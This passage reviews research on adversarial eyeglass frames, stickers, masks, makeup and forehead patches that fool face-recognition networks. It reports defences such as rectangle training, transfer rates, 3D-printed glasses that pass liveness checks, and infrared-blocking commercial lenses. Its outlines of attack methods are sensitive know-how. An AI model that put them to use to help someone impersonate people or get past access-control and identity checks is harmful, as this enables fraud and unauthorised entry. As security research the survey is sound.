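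Wu and colleagues tried limits of ε = 4 and ε = 8, on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Training made no progress at ε = 16, so they also tried a gradual version, which starts at 4 and doubles the limit after each round of training, up to 32. The network trained with ε = 8 did best against frames, but its accuracy was below 40% once the attack was strong enough. It also identified fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs correctly, a drop of nearly 30 percentage points from 98.94%, though Wu and colleagues describe it as about 20%. The gradual version did better on unaltered photographs but much worse against frames.

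Randomized smoothing did even worse. This defence adds random noise to many copies of the picture (1,000 in this test) and picks the name the network gives most often. Its accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak frame attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones.

Both defences work against the attacks they were designed for. A gradually trained network identified 74% of faces when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8, while the undefended network identified none. Smoothing kept accuracy at 83% against whole-image changes with a Euclidean length of 3, compared with 3% without smoothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training is effective but prepares the network for the wrong kind of change.

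A faint change of 8 in each of the picture's 150,528 colour values adds up to about 1.2 million. A frame that changes roughly 9,800 values by 127 each, half the scale, adds up to about the same, but its changes are 16 times as large and all in one place. A network trained only on faint changes has not had to learn to discount one part of the face when it conflicts strongly with the rest. Smoothing probably fails for a related reason. The noise differs in each of the 1,000 copies and tends to cancel out, while the frame's pattern is the same in all of them.

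### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues replaced the faint changes with a rectangle full of computed colours, placed wherever on the picture it does the most harm. They reasoned that frames, stickers and similar attacks all cover part of the object, and that the need to avoid suspicion limits the size of the covered area more than its shape or position. For each training photograph, the computer does the following:

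1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture in steps of five pixels and finds the position where the recogniser's loss is highest.
2. It fixes the rectangle there and computes a harmful pattern inside it with 30 or 50 steps of PGD, changing each colour value by up to half the scale.
3. It trains the network to give the correct name for the result.

The rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the picture. A 100-by-50 rectangle has almost 900 possible positions in the first step, and each requires a pass through the network. A faster version uses the gradient to choose the 30 most sensitive positions and tries only those. In the published examples, the rectangles covered the eyes or the upper lip, which made the faces harder for people to recognise too. To keep giving the right name, the network presumably has to learn to use whatever part of the face is still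 visible.

The rectangles don't have the shape of glasses, so the frames were a new kind of attack for the network. It still resisted them far better than the networks with the other two defences did. The faster search weakened the defence slightly. The rectangle's proportions hardly mattered if the computer ran enough steps inside it.

Wu and colleagues show accuracy against the frames in a graph but give no figures. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with that study, puts the improvement at 80%. This presumably means percentage points, because an undefended network's accuracy under this attack is close to zero and an 80% relative gain would be negligible.

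More exact figures exist for another attack on the same ten-person task, a square patch designed to work on many faces. They also show the price and the limits of the defence:

| Share of the picture covered by the patch | Undefended | Faint-change training (ε up to 16) | Rectangle training (100 × 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 81% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 98% |
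| 20% | 10% | 24% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% | 24% |

Rectangle training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered faces, and it worked well against attacks covering up to about twice the area of the training rectangles. It mostly failed against attacks covering 25% of the picture. The larger frames from 2016 covered only 10%, but an attacker who knows about the defence could use something bigger than glasses.

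The frame test was reasonably demanding. The attacker computed each pattern on the retrained network, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. Wu and colleagues also argue that printed frames would do no better than these digital ones, because printing and photographing only make the attack harder. But they used the 2016 search largely as published, and a search designed around the defence might find patterns that the 2016 search missed.

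### The same defence on other networks

Tong and colleagues retested rectangle training on five closed-set recognisers, each covering 100 people. One used Parkhi's design, one was a FaceNet model and three were ArcFace models of different depths. The test used one photograph of each person, and the attack edited the frames in the image files over 200 steps. Without rectangle training, a white-box attacker dodged each network in 98% to 100% of attempts.

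After rectangle training, the Parkhi network correctly named more than 70% of the people in adversarial frames, up from 1%. This experiment used ten times as many people as the first study. The defence was considerably less effective on the FaceNet model. Tong and colleagues do not explain why, but they conclude that defences need testing on several networks and against several kinds of attack.

The effect of rectangle training depended just as much on the kind of attack. On the FaceNet model, it cut the success rate of patterned face masks from 100% to 24% but did much less against frames. On the Parkhi network, it worked well against frames but did very little against masks.

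Results for newer defences against other patches are weak evidence of how well they would work against glasses. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) presents DIFFender, which uses an image generator to find a patch and restore the picture underneath. Its face-recognition test compared several defences on a FaceNet model, using patches from two other attacks, GDPA and RHDE. One of the defences, Jedi, raised accuracy from 56% to 74% against GDPA patches, but only from 43% to 44% against RHDE patches.

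## Since 2021: frames beside other accessories and commercial eyewear

Tong and colleagues also tested attacks on recognisers without the rectangle-training defence. They compared eyeglass frames with three other ways of altering a face, and varied how much the attacker knew about the network.

### Frames, stickers, masks and faint changes

The five closed-set recognisers in that study started as public embedding models, to which Tong and colleagues added a final layer and further training. Here they also tested the embedding models in their original form. They attacked the recognisers with:

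- frames in the style of 2016
- stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the picture
- a face mask with a grid of 128 coloured squares, coarse enough to print on cloth
- a faint change to the whole picture, of at most 8 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255

Everything happened in image files. An attacker without access to the recogniser computed the pattern on surrogate networks. If the attacker didn't know the architecture, the surrogates were the other four designs, attacked together. If the attacker didn't have the training photographs, the surrogates learned from other photographs. The table gives the success rates of frames at dodging the closed-set classifiers, by what the attacker knew:

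| Recogniser | Neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhi | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| **Average** | **11%** | **13%** | **55%** | **99%** |

The test counted a dodge whenever the network ranked a wrong name first, with no acceptance threshold. It used one photograph per person, so each percentage point represents one person. The rates also include anyone the network would have misidentified without the frames, so the pattern may not have caused any of the 3% recorded for the largest ArcFace model.

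Impersonation depended even more on access to the network itself. Frames succeeded in 82% of attempts on average when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The average fell to 8% when the attacker knew only the architecture, and most of that came from a 28% rate on FaceNet. The success rate was no higher than 2% on any recogniser when the attacker didn't know the architecture.

Averaged over the five classifiers, the four kinds of alteration compare as follows for dodging:

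| Alteration | Neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Faint change to the whole picture | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |

The type of disguise made little difference when the attacker had full knowledge of the face recognition model. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, attacks that made faint changes to the whole image transferred far better than anything a person could wear.

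### Architecture or training data

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. With frames, knowing the architecture raised the average dodging rate by 44 percentage points, while knowing the training photographs raised it by 2. But the design of the test probably exaggerates the difference.

The replacement photographs were very similar to the originals because they came from the same collection and showed the same 100 people. Even the attacker with "zero knowledge" therefore knew who was on the list and had pictures of them, so having the exact training photographs could not add much.

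Knowing the architecture may also have given the attacker some of the weights. The researchers started each classifier from a public embedding model. If they started the surrogates the same way, which the paper does not specify, the attacker's network and the target began with identical weights and differed only in their later training. The 55% would then show the danger of adapting a public model, and an attacker who knew only the design of a network trained from scratch might succeed much less often.

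A comparison of embedding models partly avoids this problem. Faint changes computed on one FaceNet model fooled another, trained on a different collection, 94% of the time. The rate was only about 50% between ArcFace models of different depths trained on the same collection. This supports the conclusion about architecture only for faint changes, not for frames.

Two standard techniques for improving transfer did little for frames. One attacks several surrogates at once, and the other, momentum, carries part of each step over into the next. For an attacker with only the training photographs, using both raised the dodging rate on the 50-layer ArcFace classifier from 5% to 12% for frames and from 35% to 90% for faint changes.

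Frames transferred better to the original embedding models than to the closed-set versions. When the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data, frames dodged Parkhi's model 79% of the time and FaceNet 54% of the time, compared with 23% and 13% for the closed-set versions. Frames also did better than the other three alterations on Parkhi's model.

The definition of success probably explains part of the increase. In verification, dodging only requires the similarity to the wearer's stored photograph to fall below the threshold; no other name has to rank first. Tong and colleagues set the threshold to accept one stranger in a thousand. This is fairly strict, which makes dodging easier but impersonation harder. Wearable disguises computed on other embedding models mostly achieved impersonation less than 10% of the time.

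*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) describes printed frames as possible only for a white-box attacker. That is nearly right for impersonation but too strong for dodging, given these results and the partial transfer of worn frames in the trials by Sharif and colleagues. The paper used this supposed limitation as a reason to switch to beards, marks and makeup.

### Moving to other parts of the face

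Many researchers moved away from glasses. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* classifies 46 physical attacks by the object that carries the pattern, and eyeglasses appear once, for the 2016 frames. This count slightly understates the use of glasses, since only five of the 46 attacks target face recognition, and the survey classifies the greyscale ArcFace glasses by Pautov and colleagues as a "patch".

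In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity from cameras, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) attribute the move to the frame's small area. Tong and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their mask beat the frames, but their stickers did worse than the frames against the closed-set classifiers, despite covering about three times the area of a standard 2016 frame. The stickers sat on the cheeks and forehead, which the researchers consider less important for recognition, so position seems to matter as well as size.

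Later studies tried these alternatives, with different wearers, recognisers and thresholds, so their rates do not rank the disguises:

- **3D-printed textures.** Wei and colleagues describe AT3D, a patterned mesh shaped to fit the face, which got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.
- **Forehead patches.** Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a greyscale patch from soft-edged spots, using about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace surrogate. When ten people wore it on video, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which had played no part in the design, in 92% to 99%.
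- **Makeup.** Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. Their best pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten recognisers from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern reduced it to 94.9%.

The forehead patch depended on the strip just above the eyebrows, close to where glasses sit. Removing that strip almost eliminated the patch's effect, while trimming the top made little difference. The patch's high success rate on FaceNet also needs a control, because an unoptimised piece of someone else's forehead fooled FaceNet 64% to 68% of the time in image files. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no trial in which anyone wore an unoptimised patch.

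*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents DiPA, which displays the adversarial pattern on a smartphone screen, so the pattern can change and needs no printing. The attack targeted a commercial camera whose software the attacker could not inspect. According to the paper, earlier evaluations rarely included this setting.

### Five wearers in 3D-printed glasses

Glasses did not disappear from physical trials. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, tested 3D-printed ones on five volunteers. Their method, Face3DAdv, addresses a weakness of the 2016 search, which moved the pattern only within the plane of the picture:

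1. Reconstruct the wearer's face in three dimensions from one photograph.
2. Put the pattern on the surface of the reconstructed face.
3. Render the face from different angles and in different light.
4. Measure how far each picture is from the target's photograph, and adjust the pattern to reduce the distance.

The computer picks each condition with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its loss, so it picks the hardest conditions most often. If the loss is 1.0 with the head turned and 0.5 with the head straight, it picks the turned head 62% of the time. In simulation, this weighting changed success rates by less than three percentage points compared with picking conditions evenly, so most of the benefit must come from other parts of the method.

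For the trial, Yang and colleagues photographed each volunteer with a fixed camera in natural light, assigned them a target from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset and attached the printed glasses to their face. The volunteers then reproduced set poses and lighting conditions. The recogniser was CosFace, an embedding model, with its threshold set to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the same dataset. The researchers compared their method with GenAP, Xiao and colleagues' attack, which draws patterns resembling parts of faces.

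| Result for worn glasses | GenAP | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, head moving up and down | 42.4% | 64.6% |
| Impersonation, head turning left and right | 53.5% | 69.4% |
| Impersonation, changing light | 57.7% | 72.4% |
| Passed a commercial liveness check | 5.1% | 85.5% |

These are high rates for impersonation with a threshold, though the threshold was more lenient than would be suitable for a payment system. The paper does not specify whether the attacker had access to CosFace. In simulations with photographs from the same collection, Face3DAdv succeeded 87% to 99% of the time with access to CosFace and 32% to 47% of the time when it used another network. The rates for the worn glasses fall between these ranges, so they could reflect either a white-box attack weakened by printing or unusually good transfer from another network.

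The liveness result is the most useful addition to the earlier evidence. GenAP's glasses fooled the recogniser about half the time but rarely passed the liveness check, so a system using both would have stopped most of those attempts. Yang and colleagues attribute Face3DAdv's better result to its textures, which hardly change the depth of the face. They call this result "imperceptibility", although it measures whether software accepted the picture rather than whether a person noticed the glasses.

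The trial is also not quite a retest of the 2016 design. Yang and colleagues list the "eyeglass" shape they took from GenAP separately from the "eyeglass frame" of Sharif and colleagues. Someone with ordinary spectacles and a sheet of photo paper could not reproduce the trial.

### How well the objections of 2026 hold up

Borsukiewicz and colleagues object that glasses and patches are sensitive to how a camera captures the image, and that users may struggle to make good copies. They also say current physical attacks often need special equipment or a separate design for each person. The earlier trials support some of these objections, more strongly for impersonation than for dodging.

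Capture conditions affect how well these attacks work. Wei and colleagues note that early patches lost much of their effect because their designers had not modelled the camera's processing. In the 2019 trials, Sharif's dodging rate under changing light fell by more than half when training left out the lighting model. But with suitable training, AGN glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames with moving heads and in nearly as many under changing light. The objection therefore doesn't rule out dodging indoors, at a fixed distance, against a known network.

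Face paint had the same problem. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to predict how their patterns would look on a face. For the best pattern, the recognisers' average accuracy was 26% on the generated pictures and 80% on real painted faces. Their result for worn patterns is much weaker than the AGN's 97%, but their test was harder because they used one pattern for everyone and had computed it on only one of the ten recognisers.

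Inaccurate printing hinders impersonation more than dodging. An ordinary inkjet printer was enough for the 2016 frames, but in 2019 Sharif and colleagues abandoned ten impersonation targets, mainly because colours printed badly.

Greyscale patterns might fool face recognition more often than colour ones. In image files, the greyscale forehead patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues fooled ArcFace 81% of the time, compared with 70% for a colour version, and fooled FaceNet 86% of the time, compared with 58%. It is unknown whether the same holds for the area of an eyeglass frame. Pautov and colleagues printed greyscale glasses but made no colour version for comparison.

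Every worn trial of frames so far has needed a separate design for each person. The universal frames of Sharif and colleagues avoided this in image files, but each person could use whichever of ten designs worked. Tong and colleagues made a single design for a whole group, changing the pattern at each step to suit the person it disguised worst. On the closed-set classifiers, one frame shared by five people worked for 88% of them on average, but with 20 people the rate fell to 20%. On the embedding models, it was still 79% with 20 people.

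The researchers measured those rates with a white-box attack on the same photographs they used to compute the patterns, so the rates don't show that the frame would work for a stranger. Shared designs for impersonation are further off, and Tong and colleagues call an effective universal impersonation attack an open problem.

Ordinary glasses gave no protection in the face-paint study. People who normally wore glasses posed with and without them, and recognition accuracy was on average 1.88 percentage points higher with the glasses on. The FaceNet models were the exception. The glasses may have given the recognisers an extra feature to match, or they may have covered some of the paint.

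### Glasses that block infrared light

Most "anti-facial-recognition" glasses on sale in 2026 work differently from adversarial frames. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) reports that a growing number of eyewear brands are developing such products. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes glasses from the brand Reflectacles as designed to block, absorb or reflect the infrared light that some cameras use to map a face. Reflectacles' product page, *Ghost*, lists one model at $208.

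Zenni Optical, an online retailer, sells a lens coating called ID Guard that reflects near-infrared light and has a faint pink sheen. Neither the coating nor the Reflectacles lenses carry a pattern computed to fool a neural network. Unlike the light-emitting goggles of 2013, they have no lamps.

According to Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025), the lens reflected "up to 80%" of near-infrared wavelengths in testing. If this means 80% of the light, 20% of the light from a camera's infrared lamp passes through the lens to the eye, and 20% of the light the eye reflects passes back through the lens. The camera then receives about 4% of what it would through a perfectly clear lens, so the eye region looks dark unless the lens reflects the lamp straight back at the camera.

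This fits the test in 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses Are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*. The reporters could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID while wearing the glasses, and infrared cameras recorded the wearer's eyes as black. But they warn that face recognition would probably still work on an ordinary daylight photograph.

Stopping Face ID keeps the owner locked out of the phone, but nobody has shown that a surveillance system would mistake the owner for someone else or fail to find them in a gallery. Several participants in the face-paint study also reported that they could not unlock their phones, even though most of the recognisers still identified most of the painted faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Face ID uses a particularly strict threshold.

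The infrared tests neither support nor refute the studies of printed frames. A visible-light camera records almost the same picture with or without an infrared coating, so its success at recognising the wearer does not show how a computed colour pattern would perform. A blacked-out infrared picture does not show that such a pattern works either, because the coating removes information about the eyes, whereas the pattern adds misleading information around them. The near-infrared glasses by Cohen and Sharif are a separate case because they carry a computed pattern.

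The two kinds of glasses also stop working for different reasons. Bruce Schneier warns in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that even a tested product may fail against a new version of the recognition software. His warning about clothing applies equally to printed frames, which often lose much of their effect on a different network. An infrared coating depends less on the software but offers no protection once the operator switches to a camera that uses visible light.
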